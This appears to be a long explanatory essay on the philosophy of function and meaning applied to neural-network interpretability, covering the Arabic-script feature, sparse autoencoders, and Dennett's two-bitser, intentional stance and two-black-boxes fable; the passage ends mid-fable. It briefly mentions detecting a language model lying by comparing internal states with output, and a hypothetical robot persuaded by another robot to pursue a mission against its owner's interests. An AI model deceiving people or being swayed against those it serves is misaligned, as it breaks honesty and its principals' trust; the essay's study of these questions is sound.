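# Whether causal structure fixes function and meaning in neural networks, and the role of the intentional stance in interpreting them

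## What it means to give part of a neural network a function or a meaning

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks inside trained neural networks for the parts and processes that produce their behaviour. Researchers routinely describe these parts by what they do or what they mean. They might say that one part detects edges in an image, another keeps track of open brackets, and another represents a language. Philosophers have argued for decades about what makes such descriptions true, mostly with brains, organs and simple machines in mind. The same question now arises for neural networks, such as which facts, if any, make it correct to say that a pattern of numbers inside a language model represents Arabic text.

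The Arabic example comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic picked out a pattern in the internal numbers of a very small language model and named it the Arabic script feature. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the model's training tokens (the words and word fragments it reads), but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. The feature also misses some Arabic. In one random sample, it was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a different feature was active in exactly those places.

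Then they set the feature to zero, which made the model worse at predicting the Arabic tokens in a passage and better at predicting a full stop. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value. The model would normally continue counting, but its continuation shifted towards Arabic script.

All of that is measurement. The statement that the feature *represents* Arabic script adds that the feature is for something: registering Arabic script is its job, and not just one of the many things that go along with its being active. It also adds that the feature can be wrong. If it comes on in the middle of an English sentence, anyone who accepts the label will call that a false alarm. But the activation statistics contain no false alarms. They contain 81% of one thing and 19% of another. (Some of that 19% may be the fault of the yardstick, since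 the researchers scored "Arabic script" with a statistical stand-in based on character codes.)

### How a network produces activations, and how researchers read them

A language model is a long arithmetic procedure. It turns each token of a text into a list of numbers and passes the lists through layers. A layer multiplies the numbers by a table of fixed values, the weights, and applies a simple rule to the results, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Some layers also mix in information from earlier tokens. The network's individual units are called neurons, and the numbers they take on while the network processes an input are its activations. The model converts its last activations into a probability for each possible next token.

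Nobody sets the weights by hand. During training, the model predicts the next token of a real text, a formula scores how far the prediction was from the actual token, and an algorithm slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have improved the score. Bricken and colleagues trained their model this way on a dataset of 100 billion tokens. As *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out, this kind of training registers only whether a continuation is probable given the preceding words, not whether it is false or incoherent. Later rounds of training, which reward good answers, do select against falsehood and incoherence. So, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

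A single neuron usually doesn't show clearly what a model has learned. One neuron in the Anthropic model, for example, is active for a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more meaningful patterns than it has neurons by giving each pattern its own combination of neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or other patterns in the activations that they treat as one unit and label with a meaning. A direction specifies a relative amount of activation for each neuron. Researchers use the word "feature" loosely, though. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things they call features: neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary, and components of circuits. It attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement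 about the right level of analysis.

The learned dictionary comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large stock:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations (512 of them in the Anthropic model), $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how active that feature is, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. Training the autoencoder means making the following quantity small, where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the rewritten version of $\mathbf{x}$:

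$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(\mathbf{x})|$$

The left-hand term penalizes inaccurate rewriting, the right-hand term penalizes using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Bricken and colleagues mostly analysed a dictionary of 4,096 features, eight for every neuron. The autoencoder is not given the model's output, so the effects on output that they found by altering features are a separate check. But they left open whether the model is in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

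A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as the length of a sentence, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers need an intervention, which means deliberately changing an internal state and observing what follows, as in the tests that switched the Arabic feature off or held it on. A circuit is a set of features or other components, together with the connections through which they jointly produce some behaviour. These are working definitions, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

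### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" has another, more serious ambiguity. It sometimes refers to something inside the model and sometimes to a property of the input, such as being a curve or having a positive tone. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend the philosophers' distinction between a vehicle, which is the physical state that represents something, and its content, which is what that state represents. In the Arabic case, the vehicle is a direction to which 27 neurons contribute substantially, and the content is supposed to be Arabic script.

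People can agree completely about the vehicle and still disagree about the content. The direction might stand for Arabic script, the Arabic language, or the prospect that an Arabic character comes next. The model often receives an Arabic character as two tokens, each a fragment of the character's computer code, and the feature is typically active only on the last of them. Someone could therefore seriously propose that it represents the ends of certain two-part codes, and that talk of a script is a human interpretation.

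### Two notions of function

"Function" has two well-developed senses, and they can assign different functions to the same feature. Asking what the feature's function is may therefore not settle which of these contents it has.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, ties function to a style of explanation. We often explain a system's capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities of its parts, as when we explain a factory's output by the task done at each point on the assembly line. A part's role function is what it contributes to the capacity of the whole. The heart functions as a pump because its pumping is part of the explanation of how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and wastes. The noise it makes plays no part in that explanation. Cummins accepts that this makes function relative to the capacity one wants to explain. If hearing the heartbeat had some psychological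 effect, it would be appropriate to say "the heart functions as a noise-maker" when explaining that effect.

On this view, a part's function need not explain why the part exists. Cummins imagines a stone that fell from a ruined building and lodged in a mosaic, where local people have for centuries used its shadow to tell the time. Telling the time is the stone's function, although nobody put it there for that purpose.

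A part's selected function is the effect for which it was selected, by evolution, by a designer or by training, so it explains why the part is there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander are the philosophers most closely associated with this notion. Its great attraction is that it allows for malfunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin. Secreting melatonin is still its function, because evolution selected such glands for doing so. Cummins's definition requires a part to be able to perform its function, so the damaged gland would have lost that function. Some of his allies answer that biology can do without a notion of malfunction. Others say that a part malfunctions when it behaves in a statistically unusual way.

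There is quite good evidence that the Arabic feature has a role function. It contributes to the model's predictions in an account of how the model predicts Arabic tokens, and those predictions get worse without it. None of the tests is evidence for or against a selected function, because attributing one means claiming that training gave the weights their current values *because* they had this effect.

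### Why content must allow for error

If a state represents whatever causes it, regardless of its function, then it can never misrepresent anything. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Joan has a type of belief that cats usually cause, but one day a small fox causes it. We would like to say that Joan has mistaken a fox for a cat. But if the belief means whatever causes it, it means "cat or small fox", and Joan is right. This is the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor pressed in 1987.

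A belief that today is sunny must be false on a cloudy day. If no weather could make it false, it would not be a belief about the weather. So an account of content has to allow a state to occur when the thing it represents is absent, and it has to explain why the state is then in error.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply the problem to machine learning, where much of the evidence that a model represents something consists of correlations between its activations and properties of the input. Correlations cannot separate "Arabic script" from "Arabic script or whatever was in the other 19%". The second label fits the activation data better because it has no exceptions, which is a reason to doubt that fit should be the only standard. Some practical hopes for interpretability also depend on the answer. Williams and colleagues discuss attempts to catch a model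 lying by comparing its internal "beliefs" with its output, which makes sense only if the internal states have contents that could be true or false.

### Open questions and questions without an answer

Rival labels for a feature can be a minor problem or a deep one, depending on why more than one still fits. Suppose researchers had tested the Arabic feature only on text in the Arabic language. "Arabic language" and "Arabic script" would have fitted their data equally well. This is called underdetermination, which means that facts of one kind are compatible with several rival attributions, though other facts may decide between them. In this case, other facts favor "Arabic script", because the feature is also active on Farsi and Urdu, which use the same script. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that underdetermination causes much of the fragility of interpretability results,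 since explanations that fit the observed data equally well can differ in what they predict for new data.

Indeterminacy is worse, because no fact decides between the rivals and so there is nothing left to discover. The term comes from W. V. O. Quine's work on translation, where, in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, "nothing objective in the world can decide which translation is the right one". Quine thought that some talk of belief is also like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, one of his examples was belief in the essential nobility of man, where there may be nothing in a person's behaviour or nerves to separate conviction from lip service. The same would be true of a network if researchers had every weight, every activation, the result of every possible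 intervention and the full record of training, and "this is Arabic script" and "an Arabic character is coming" still fitted equally well. Researchers can easily mistake a shortage of experiments for indeterminacy, or keep running experiments on a question that has no answer.

### One chess computer, three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached these questions from the perspective of the person describing the system. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he asks how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move.

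The player could take the physical stance and predict the machine's move from its physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the electricity from component to component until the move comes out of the printer. This would work in principle, but Dennett calls it "a pointless and herculean labor". The physical stance is properly used for breakdowns, because the player needs it to predict, for example, that an unplugged machine will do nothing.

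From the design stance, the player predicts what the machine will do by working out what its program's instructions yield, whatever the machine is made of. The prediction holds as long as every part works as designed.

Or the player can ignore the circuits and code and ask what the best move would be, given the goal of checkmate, the rules of chess and the machine's information about the board. This is the intentional stance, which predicts that the machine will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. It assumes that the machine works and is well designed, so it fails wherever the programmers left a weakness. Dennett already thought in 1971 that this was the only practical way to play against the best programs, which had become too complex for their own designers to follow.

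Dennett considered it misplaced to worry about whether the computer *really* has beliefs, because he had claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to it explains and predicts what it does. The choice of stance is pragmatic. The intentional stance suits someone playing against the computer, the design stance suits someone redesigning it, and the physical stance suits someone repairing it.

A trained network fits this scheme a little awkwardly. Researchers can inspect every weight and activation, but for the design stance they have no hand-written program to consult, only the training objective and whatever they can reconstruct. People can also easily switch stances without noticing. The forum post *Making the “stance” explicit* discusses the remark that GPT is "just a text predictor". From the design stance, that is a fair description of what the developers trained it to do, but the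 word "just" adds the claim that no other stance is worth taking.

Dennett's later work relies heavily on rationales. A rationale is the reason a design or an action is good, whether or not anyone ever represented that reason. For example, a chess program may move its king to a protected square early in the game. The king's safety is the rationale for those moves even if no line of the code refers to it.

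The dispute over claims like the one about Arabic script is about what fixes a part's function or meaning, and there are three answers. The first is that causal structure fixes it, so what a part computes follows from how the network behaves under interventions. Researchers make this idea precise with a relation called causal abstraction. The second is that history fixes it, so a feature means what selection or training shaped it to register. Dennett's answer is that nothing fixes it beyond the best interpretation of what the part would be good for. He defended this with the example of a coin-checking device called the two-bitser.

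## Dennett's view that causes and history leave function and meaning open

*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett 1988) describes a "two-bitser", the part of an American drinks machine that tests coins. A quarter (a 25-cent coin) normally puts the tester into a physical state Dennett calls Q, naturally read as "this is a genuine US quarter", and the machine accepts the coin. The tester sometimes rejects good quarters, though, and certain worthless metal discs, or slugs, also reliably put it into Q. The laws of physics explain its response to those slugs exactly as they explain its response to quarters.

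The owners would still call accepting a slug a mistake. If someone instead described the tester as a detector of quarters-or-slugs, accepting a slug would be correct. This is the disjunction problem again, and Dennett's solution for this device is that it is a quarter-detector only because the people who design, build, own and use it want it to detect quarters. They may put up with its mistakes, since a better tester could cost more than the slugs do.

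Dennett then imagines that someone ships a tester straight from the American factory to Panama and installs it in a drinks machine. Panama's quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 look different from US quarters but have the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal, because American mints struck them from the same stock. Standard vending machines could not tell the two coins apart. Dennett learned this from a rare-coin dealer. The tester itself is unchanged, and it goes into the same physical state for the same objects as before. But accepting a quarter-balboa was a mistake in the United States, where the coin was a slug, and is correct in Panama, where the US quarter is the slug. Dennett marks the difference by giving the state a new name, QB.

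Dennett asks when the tester's state Q, which means "quarter", becomes QB, which means "quarter-balboa". He imagines that the tester has a counter, which nobody resets when the tester is flown to Panama after ten years of American service. Perhaps its first response to a quarter-balboa is then a sort of force-of-habit error, in which it mistakes the coin for a quarter. He thinks the answer depends on why the tester is there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, its first response is correct, whatever the counter shows. If it arrived by accident, its first response means nothing. Its later states will mean "quarter-balboa" once somebody in a position to do so has noticed how useful it is and put it to work.

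The same thing could happen to part of a neural network. Suppose engineers reused the Arabic script feature to detect the ends of two-part character codes. They would not have to change any weights, but different activations would now count as false alarms.

### Original and derived intentionality

Few philosophers object to any of this when it concerns only vending machines. When Dennett brought up coin testers in a discussion in 1985, Jerry Fodor immediately replied that they were irrelevant, because artifacts have only derived intentionality, or aboutness. An encyclopedia is about thousands of things, but only because people wrote it and use it to inform one another, so its intentionality derives from theirs. On this view, the same is true of a computer that answers questions from the encyclopedia, and of a chess computer whose internal states are about positions on the board. Original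 intentionality does not derive from anything else. Dennett found that Fodor, John Searle and Fred Dretske all attributed it to human minds, although they disagreed about a great deal.

Dennett offers a test for whether someone believes in original intentionality. Jones sees a horse and believes that it is one. Someone then moves him to a planet that has schmorses instead of horses. Only a trained biologist with special equipment can tell the two animals apart. When Jones looks at a schmorse, does he falsely believe that it is a horse, or truly believe that it is a schmorse? People who are sure there is an answer, however hard it is to find, believe in original intentionality. Dennett thinks that Jones is in the same position as the coin tester.

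To make this more plausible, he asks the reader to design a robot. You want to see the 25th century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. Your children cannot look after the capsule for 400 years, and a fixed installation around it couldn't move if somebody decided to run a freeway through the site. So you build a giant robot to carry the capsule. The robot has to find energy and notice and avoid danger, and it may have to compete or ally with other people's robots. Because you will be asleep, it also has to make its own plans, monitor its own states and report on them. Some of its projects may last a century, and some may go against your interests, for example if another robot talks it into a different mission.

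If artifacts have only derived intentionality, then everything this robot means, however clever it is, derives from your wish to reach 2401. But Dennett argues that the biologist Richard Dawkins describes living things in much the same way, as survival machines for genes. Our own intentionality would then derive from natural selection, which has no mind or foresight.

A believer in original intentionality could answer Dennett by granting that the robot has it too. Dretske was willing to do so, provided that the robot had learned from its own experience. This concedes Dennett's claim that there is no sharp line between people and artifacts, but not his claim that meaning is indeterminate, which does not follow from derivation alone. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, noticed that Dennett repeatedly moves from "derived" to "hence indeterminate", or at least potentially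 so, and could not see what justified the "hence". The value of a twenty-dollar bill derives entirely from other people's practices, yet it is exactly twenty dollars. Dennett therefore needs further premises about where meaning derives from and what that source leaves unsettled.

### The argument in steps

He supplies them partly in the same paper and partly in a later one, *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990). Together they give this argument:

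1. A state can be an error only relative to a norm, that is, a standard for what the device should be doing.
2. The mechanism supplies no norm. It responds to quarters and slugs according to the same physical laws.
3. The maker's intention supplies one, but later use can override it, as happened in Panama.
4. A later user's choice is not final either. It is one more event in the device's history, and it needs interpreting like any other.
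5. Natural selection is the source of the norms for people and animals, and it never represented its reasons. It left no text for anyone to consult.
6. So where several interpretations of a function have good support, no fact decides between them. Meaning depends on function, so no fact decides between the corresponding meanings.

Dennett's third step extends an idea from literary criticism to inventors. William Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley had argued that it is a fallacy to treat an author's intention as the authority on what a poem means. Similarly, someone can set out to make an alarm clock and produce, at best, a new kind of paperweight. Turing and von Neumann might have disowned the use of their computing machine as a word processor, but it is still a very good one.

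If the brain contained sentences in a language of thought, and scientists could read them, this inner record of a person's intention would sometimes help settle what the person meant. Dennett gives a silly example in which Paul scribbles "GRAND LEGS—SEIZE OURS!" just before lapsing into a coma. A brain scan reveals that he was writing in French, in which the words mean "large legacy, sixteen bears". His rich uncle has left him sixteen dancing bears and no fortune.

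But Dennett also describes a time when he stood in as a baseball umpire and jerked his thumb up, the signal for "out", while yelling "safe". He could not say which he had meant. If a scan had found both intentions written in the appropriate places in his brain, investigators would have had a second text to interpret, with the same conflict in it. Any inner sentence needs interpreting too. This is a good argument against assuming that inner sentences must settle what people mean, but it does not show that they never do, since one does in the case of Paul's bears.

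Natural selection offers no such text even in principle, unless one counts the activities of breeders. Dennett imagines sending Martian biologists a laying hen, a Pekingese, a barn swallow and a cheetah, and asking which ones human breeders had shaped. The Martians might guess right about the hen, because she neglects her eggs, and wrong about the swallow, because it likes to nest in buildings and so looks like a pet. The design itself may not show whether anyone ever had its rationale in mind. Dennett adds that the historical facts about how a design developed, even when we can discover them, are "equally neutral" about its rationale.

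### Two cases that may have no answer

Many animals, from fish to humans, have neural machinery that is very sensitive to patterns with a vertical axis of symmetry. Described cautiously, its signal means "vertical symmetry on the retina". Valentino Braitenberg asked what this machinery was for. Before there were church facades and suspension bridges, almost nothing in nature had this symmetry except another animal facing the viewer. So the signal means, roughly, "someone is looking at you", and a fish that receives it turns and prepares to flee. On this reading, symmetrical patterns of no importance to the animal cause false alarms, but they don't if the signal means only "vertical symmetry". Dennett thinks no principle fixes the exact content, and that the only support we can find for a reading comes from the functions that make sense of how the detector normally works.

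There is a similar dispute about brain research. According to *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, the philosopher Frances Egan argues that a researcher who labels a neural state "face" could equally well have labeled it "two dots above a curved line". In her view, the state correlates with both, and "face" is just easier for readers to understand.

Dennett prefers "someone is looking at you" to the retinal description of the symmetry detector, because the first explains why animals have the detector. He leaves open finer choices, such as whether to call it a predator-detector or a predator-or-mate-or-rival-detector.

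The "glug" case, Dennett's variation on Hilary Putnam's thought experiments, suits his purpose better. A tribe uses the word "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas found in their marshes. All the glug they have ever met was methane. When a visitor shows them some acetylene, they call that glug too. They are mistaken if "glug" means methane, but right if it means gaseous hydrocarbon, the wider chemical family that includes both gases. Chemistry does not favour either reading, since both are natural kinds. Nothing in the tribe's past behaviour or present dispositions does either, because they know no chemistry. Once they learn some, they will have to settle on a meaning, but that would not reveal what they had meant all along. Dennett concludes that "there is nothing to tell". Putnam and other realists must say that some further fact makes one reading correct, and it is hard to imagine what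 that fact could be.

### Whether a mechanism can supply its own norm

The coin tester has only one thing to do, so its behaviour unsurprisingly gives no grounds for calling some of its responses errors. Bennett thought this made it a bad model for minds. A thermostat's behaviour at least tends to bring about a certain temperature, but a vending machine has no goal that its "beliefs" about coins could serve. We can say that the machine makes no errors without concluding anything about animals.

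He then described an animal that catches flies and sometimes snaps up a fly-sized piece of windblown bark. It might always think that it is catching a fly, and be wrong about the bark. Or it might think, correctly, that it is catching a fly or a piece of bark. To decide between these, Bennett would look at the rest of the animal's behaviour. If it has several other ways of catching flies and passes up every other chance to eat bark, then it probably wants flies and mistakes the bark for one. This reasoning doesn't rely on evolution, just as people attributed beliefs and desires for centuries before anyone thought of evolutionary theory.

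In his reply, *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), Dennett explained that he had deliberately chosen a very simple device so that nobody would dispute the verdict. He challenged believers in deeper facts to name the features of more complicated cases that introduce a different principle, and he did not think Bennett had identified any. This seems too quick, because the animal's other dealings with flies and bark give a reason to prefer "fly" to "fly or bark", whereas a coin tester has no other dealings. Bennett thought such evidence would often fail to make content fully determinate. Even so, the second step of Dennett's argument is secure only for a device with a single simple response, and for anything with a richer range of behaviour, the evidence from that behaviour has to be examined.

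### Whether history can be neutral and still settle a function

Dennett says he agrees with Ruth Millikan that selection by the franchise-holder gives the Panamanian coin tester a new function. Yet later in the same paper he calls the franchise-holder's choice just one more event that needs interpreting, and adds that "this entrepreneur may be a fool". He wavers similarly in his 1990 paper, writing both that users decide what an artifact is for and that users are no more privileged than authors.

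These claims seem to conflict. Suppose two identical testers, in identical Panamanian machines, each accept their first quarter-balboa. The franchise-holder chose one for this job, and the other arrived by accident. Dennett would say that the chosen tester's response is correct and that the other's means nothing. The testers differ only in their histories, so history must be relevant.

The claims are compatible if "selected for its ability to detect quarter-balboas" is already an interpretation. The bare facts are that somebody ordered a tester and had it installed, and they don't settle what the franchise-holder wanted it for. At the official exchange rate, which Dennett mentions in passing, a quarter-balboa was worth 25 US cents. A franchise-holder might therefore have been glad to take either coin, in which case US quarters would not be slugs in Panama. Or he might never have thought about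 it. On this reading, selection does settle the function once we have interpreted the selection, but the bare record of events is neutral about the function.

This makes Dennett consistent, but it removes most of his agreement with Millikan. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2000), she treats what natural selection has selected for as a matter of fact, and mostly a fairly definite one, whether or not anyone can discover it. "Indeterminate evidence for history is not indeterminate history," she writes. The Martian biologists' lack of evidence shows that a design does not always reveal its history, but it does not show that the history, if they knew it, would leave the design's purpose open. Dennett relies mainly on examples of things that changed function to support that second claim. Millikan replies that a trait may lack a definite function while it is passing from one to another, but that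 this is temporary and not very interesting.

Bennett saw a further weakness in the comparison. The owners' wishes can change what counts as a mistake for a coin tester partway through its life, but the "plans" of natural selection cannot do this for an animal, because they concern where it came from.

### How much indeterminacy there is, and whether it needs Quine

Dennett's wording supports both a modest and a sweeping version of his conclusion. He grants that functional interpretation is sometimes obvious, and that the sign "KEEP OFF THE GRASS" has virtually only one meaning. In a later book, *Intuition Pumps* (2013), he endorses the cryptographer's maxim that anyone who finds one solution to a puzzle has found the only solution, except in special circumstances. But he also writes that the panda's thumb, which evolved from a wrist bone, was "no more really a wrist bone than it is a thumb",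 and that the best we can say, "here or anywhere", is that we can comfortably interpret it as a thumb. Millikan noticed that he shifts between the two versions within a single sentence of the 1990 paper. He writes there that Quine claims there *may* be no deeper facts about what people mean, and adds in a footnote that he has argued elsewhere that there *are* none.

The best way to reconcile these passages is to separate the question of whether a hidden fact makes an interpretation correct from the question of whether two interpretations ever do equally well. Dennett thinks that no hidden fact ever makes an interpretation correct, even in obvious cases. On his view, for example, no hidden fact fixes the meaning of the sign on the lawn, but the sign still has only one serious reading.

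The sixth step accepts ties between interpretations too easily. Two interpretations can both have good support just because research is at an early stage. Keeley (1999), in *Fixing content and function in neurobiological systems*, gives the example of electroreception, the ability of sharks, rays and many other animals to sense electric fields. A century earlier, nobody had imagined such a sense. Biologists came to broadly agree about it by combining studies of behaviour, neuroscience and evolutionary biology, none of which would have been enough alone. Keeley concludes that claims about function and content are uncertain and underdetermined, but that there is not enough reason to think they are also indeterminate. He thinks Dennett reaches indeterminacy through a kind of adaptationist reasoning that uses only one of these sources of evidence. Establishing a real tie requires showing that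 no further evidence could break it. The "glug" story stipulates this, but Dennett's discussion of the symmetry detector does not establish it.

Quine's thesis about translation is much more general than these examples. George states it in *Quine's Indeterminacy* as the claim that any correct translation has many equally correct rivals. Dennett counts Quine among the philosophers on his side and says that Quine shares his verdict on "glug".

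Bennett thought that Dennett was needlessly setting himself against everyone who disagrees with Quine, since Quine's thesis is about language and Dennett's main interest is in thoughts. Sentences, unlike thoughts, have separately meaningful parts, and Bennett believed that this could make their meanings definite even where thoughts are not. So a philosopher can reject Quine's thesis, as Bennett did, and consistently hold that thoughts are in general not very determinate. Bennett took no view on how much indeterminacy there is. Dennett replied that he had not thought of combining these views and had no opinion on it yet.

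Millikan argues that Quine's reasons do not apply to natural selection either. They depend on the idea that each concept gets its meaning from its inferential connections with other concepts, so an interpreter can reassign many meanings at once and make the changes balance out. But natural selection has no beliefs and makes no inferences. If it is unclear what selection favoured in an animal, the reason must be something more local, such as two conflicting selection pressures.

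Dennett does not need Quine's thesis to show that some meanings are indeterminate. Bennett already agreed that if no evidence settles which of two things an animal believes, neither answer is the right one, and that principle is enough when combined with a few cases like "glug". To show that *every* attribution has equally good rivals, Dennett would need something as strong as Quine's thesis, which the example of the coin tester in Panama cannot provide.

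### The dispute over designers' intentions

Dennett also thinks we can often judge what a thing is for more reliably by ignoring its author's statements and its development records, and looking at what it does well. In 2008, Vaesen and van Amerongen objected that people do not and should not interpret artifacts this way. In *La hermenéutica artefactual de Daniel Dennett*, León and Lawler (2019) set out Vaesen and van Amerongen's evidence and defend Dennett against it.

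Some of the evidence comes from psychology. In one experiment, Deborah Kelemen told participants about an object built to stretch clothes that had shrunk in the wash. The inventor later gave it to a friend, who regularly used it to stretch his back. Most participants still said that the object was for stretching clothes. Other experiments suggest that the inventor's intentions matter less. Participants who were told about an inventor who tried to make a mop by tying nylon strips to a pole would not call the result a mop, because nylon does not soak up water. And when a story described many people adopting a new use, participants tended to judge the object's function by that use. Vaesen and van Amerongen's argument does not depend on which findings are right, because even the researchers who play down original intentions accept that they matter to some degree, and on Dennett's account they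 should not matter at all.

León and Lawler answer that Dennett recommends the part of ordinary practice that works well and never meant to describe all of it, so a few surveys cannot refute him. This is fair, though it would be a problem for his view if people turned out to rely on designers' intentions everywhere and with great success. It is also somewhat unclear what the experiments measured, because "What is it for?" can mean "What did someone make it for?" or "What is it good for now?", and Kelemen's participants may have been correctly answering the first question.

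The objectors also give the example of a DVD player. A new owner can find the play button without the manual because it is marked with a triangle or the word "play", and this seems to depend on assuming that a designer was trying to communicate. León and Lawler reply that the designer can be hypothetical. The owner asks what a sensible designer would have meant by a triangle, which works whatever the actual designer intended. This is a good reply, and it also explains how Dennett can recommend reasoning about the "designers" of organisms, which never had any.

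The so-called Baghdad batteries are a harder case for Dennett. These ancient jars have everything they need to work as electric cells, but archaeologists agree that nobody used them that way. Each proposed electrical use failed, either because an essential component was missing from the finds or because chemical analysis showed that the necessary reaction had never taken place. The jars probably held scrolls. León and Lawler point out that Dennett takes context into account elsewhere. In one of his examples, Martians examine the chip from an old electronic typewriter and overestimate what it was meant to do, because they do not know that installing a complete computer was cheaper at the time than designing something simpler. Still, León and Lawler concede that Dennett may have to call the jars batteries in some sense, even though their owners did not know it, and that this may be a real weakness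 in his theory.

However, the evidence about the jars (missing components and absent chemical traces) concerns what people did with them, not what a designer intended. An archaeologist could therefore accept everything Dennett says against the authority of designers and still reject his claim that historical facts are neutral about what a thing is for.

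## Dennett's view that interpretation works by finding reasons

If neither a device's workings nor its history settles what it is for, an interpreter needs another way to find out. Dennett thinks we already have one, called optimality reasoning, which we use on texts, machines, animals and people. The interpreter assumes that the thing is well designed or, if it is a person, rational. The interpreter then guesses what it is for, works out how it ought to be built or behave if the guess is right, and revises the guess if the thing turns out differently.

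One of his examples is the Antikythera mechanism, a complicated assembly of bronze gears from ancient Greece, found in a shipwreck in 1900. It was almost certainly a planetarium, rather than a clock or the machinery inside a moving statue. For Dennett, the proof is that it would have been a good planetarium, since calculations of how fast its wheels turned showed that it would have accurately represented the motions of the planets as people then understood them.

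He also describes the cerce, an object that cathedral builders somehow used in constructing vaults. The architectural historian Viollet-le-Duc took it for a movable piece of staging. John Fitchen later argued that it would have been too weak to serve as staging when extended, and that using it this way would have left irregularities that the vaults don't have. He concluded that it was just an adjustable template, and he supported this by working out a more elegant way to hold up the stonework during construction. Similarly, Dennett says, if an object would have been a clearly inferior cherry-pitter, that counts against calling it one.

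These are good inferences, but someone who thinks function depends on history can accept them too, because optimality reasoning could just be a way of discovering history. The gear speeds are strong evidence about what the maker was doing, because they would be an extraordinary coincidence unless somebody had chosen them for the purpose. The missing irregularities are evidence about what the builders did, much like the missing chemical traces in the Baghdad jars.

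Dennett goes further because a thing's good present uses can differ from its original ones, as with the computing machine that became a word processor. When a robot does something ambiguous, he says, we should first ask what it ought to have meant, given what we use it for. If that gives no stable answer, we can ask its designers, but their answer may be out of date because the robot's design may have changed in response to its surroundings in ways they did not foresee.

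### Reasons that nobody had in mind

Biologists who reason like this are called adaptationists. Suppose a species of bird lays four eggs. The adaptationist assumes that four is better than three or five, and asks what would make it better. The adaptationist then does calculations about the energy needed to produce eggs, the scarcity of food and the chicks' chances of survival, and eventually reaches a candidate explanation.

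If the explanation is right, there is a good reason for laying four eggs, but neither the birds nor anyone else ever thought of it. Dennett calls such a reason a free-floating rationale. Natural selection can produce one without any search for reasons, because birds that happen to lay the better number leave more descendants and the others die out. The process looks intelligent because we see only the successes. Training a neural network could produce free-floating rationales in a similar way, since the algorithm changes the weights without representing why a change helps.

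A biologist could describe all this without mentioning reasons or purposes. Dennett thinks such a description would be enormously cumbersome and would miss a pattern that lets us predict what would happen in other circumstances. He also thinks there is no stable halfway position, because anyone who says that eyes are for seeing has to accept that natural selection selects *for* some effects of a trait and not for others.

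Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked adaptationism in a famous 1979 paper. According to Dennett, they charged that biologists can always invent a story about why a trait is for the best, so a plausible story is no proof. He agrees that it is no proof, but a story about one trait also implies other things, which can turn out to be false. If food shortages explain the four eggs, for example, well-fed birds might be expected to lay more. When such a prediction fails, the adaptationist asks what the first story left out, rather than settling for "second-rate design". Dennett thinks biologists learn most from these failures and very little when everything fits the story.

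This is a fair defence of particular stories, since it explains how evidence can refute them. But it does not make the assumption of good design testable, because when one story fails, the biologist looks for another in which the animal does the wisest thing. This would not trouble Dennett. He acknowledges that population genetics has shown that bad designs often persist, and he treats the assumption as something interpreters need in order to ask useful questions. Still, "second-rate design" is sometimes the right answer, and the method gives biologists little help in recognising when to accept it.

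### The two black boxes

Dennett (1992), in *Two Black Boxes*, uses a fable to argue that someone who could trace every physical cause would still need reasons and meanings. The fable also appears in his book *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). A copper wire connects two large boxes. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. Scientists find over billions of trials that button *a* makes the red light flash and button *b* makes the green light flash. The amber light never seems to flash.

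They tap the wire, hoping to find one kind of pulse for each button. Instead, each press sends a different string of 10,000 ones and zeros. Inside box B they find an ordinary computer with a huge program and database. They can follow any string through billions of operations to the light it turns on, and a given string always produces the same light. But changing even one digit almost always turns on the amber light, as do nearly all random strings.

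The scientists can't find anything the red strings have in common. To learn what a new string will do, they have to run it through box B or simulate the whole process. They then open box A, which contains a different computer running a different program. The program uses a clock to vary its output, which explains why the strings never repeat but not why button *a* always produces red ones.

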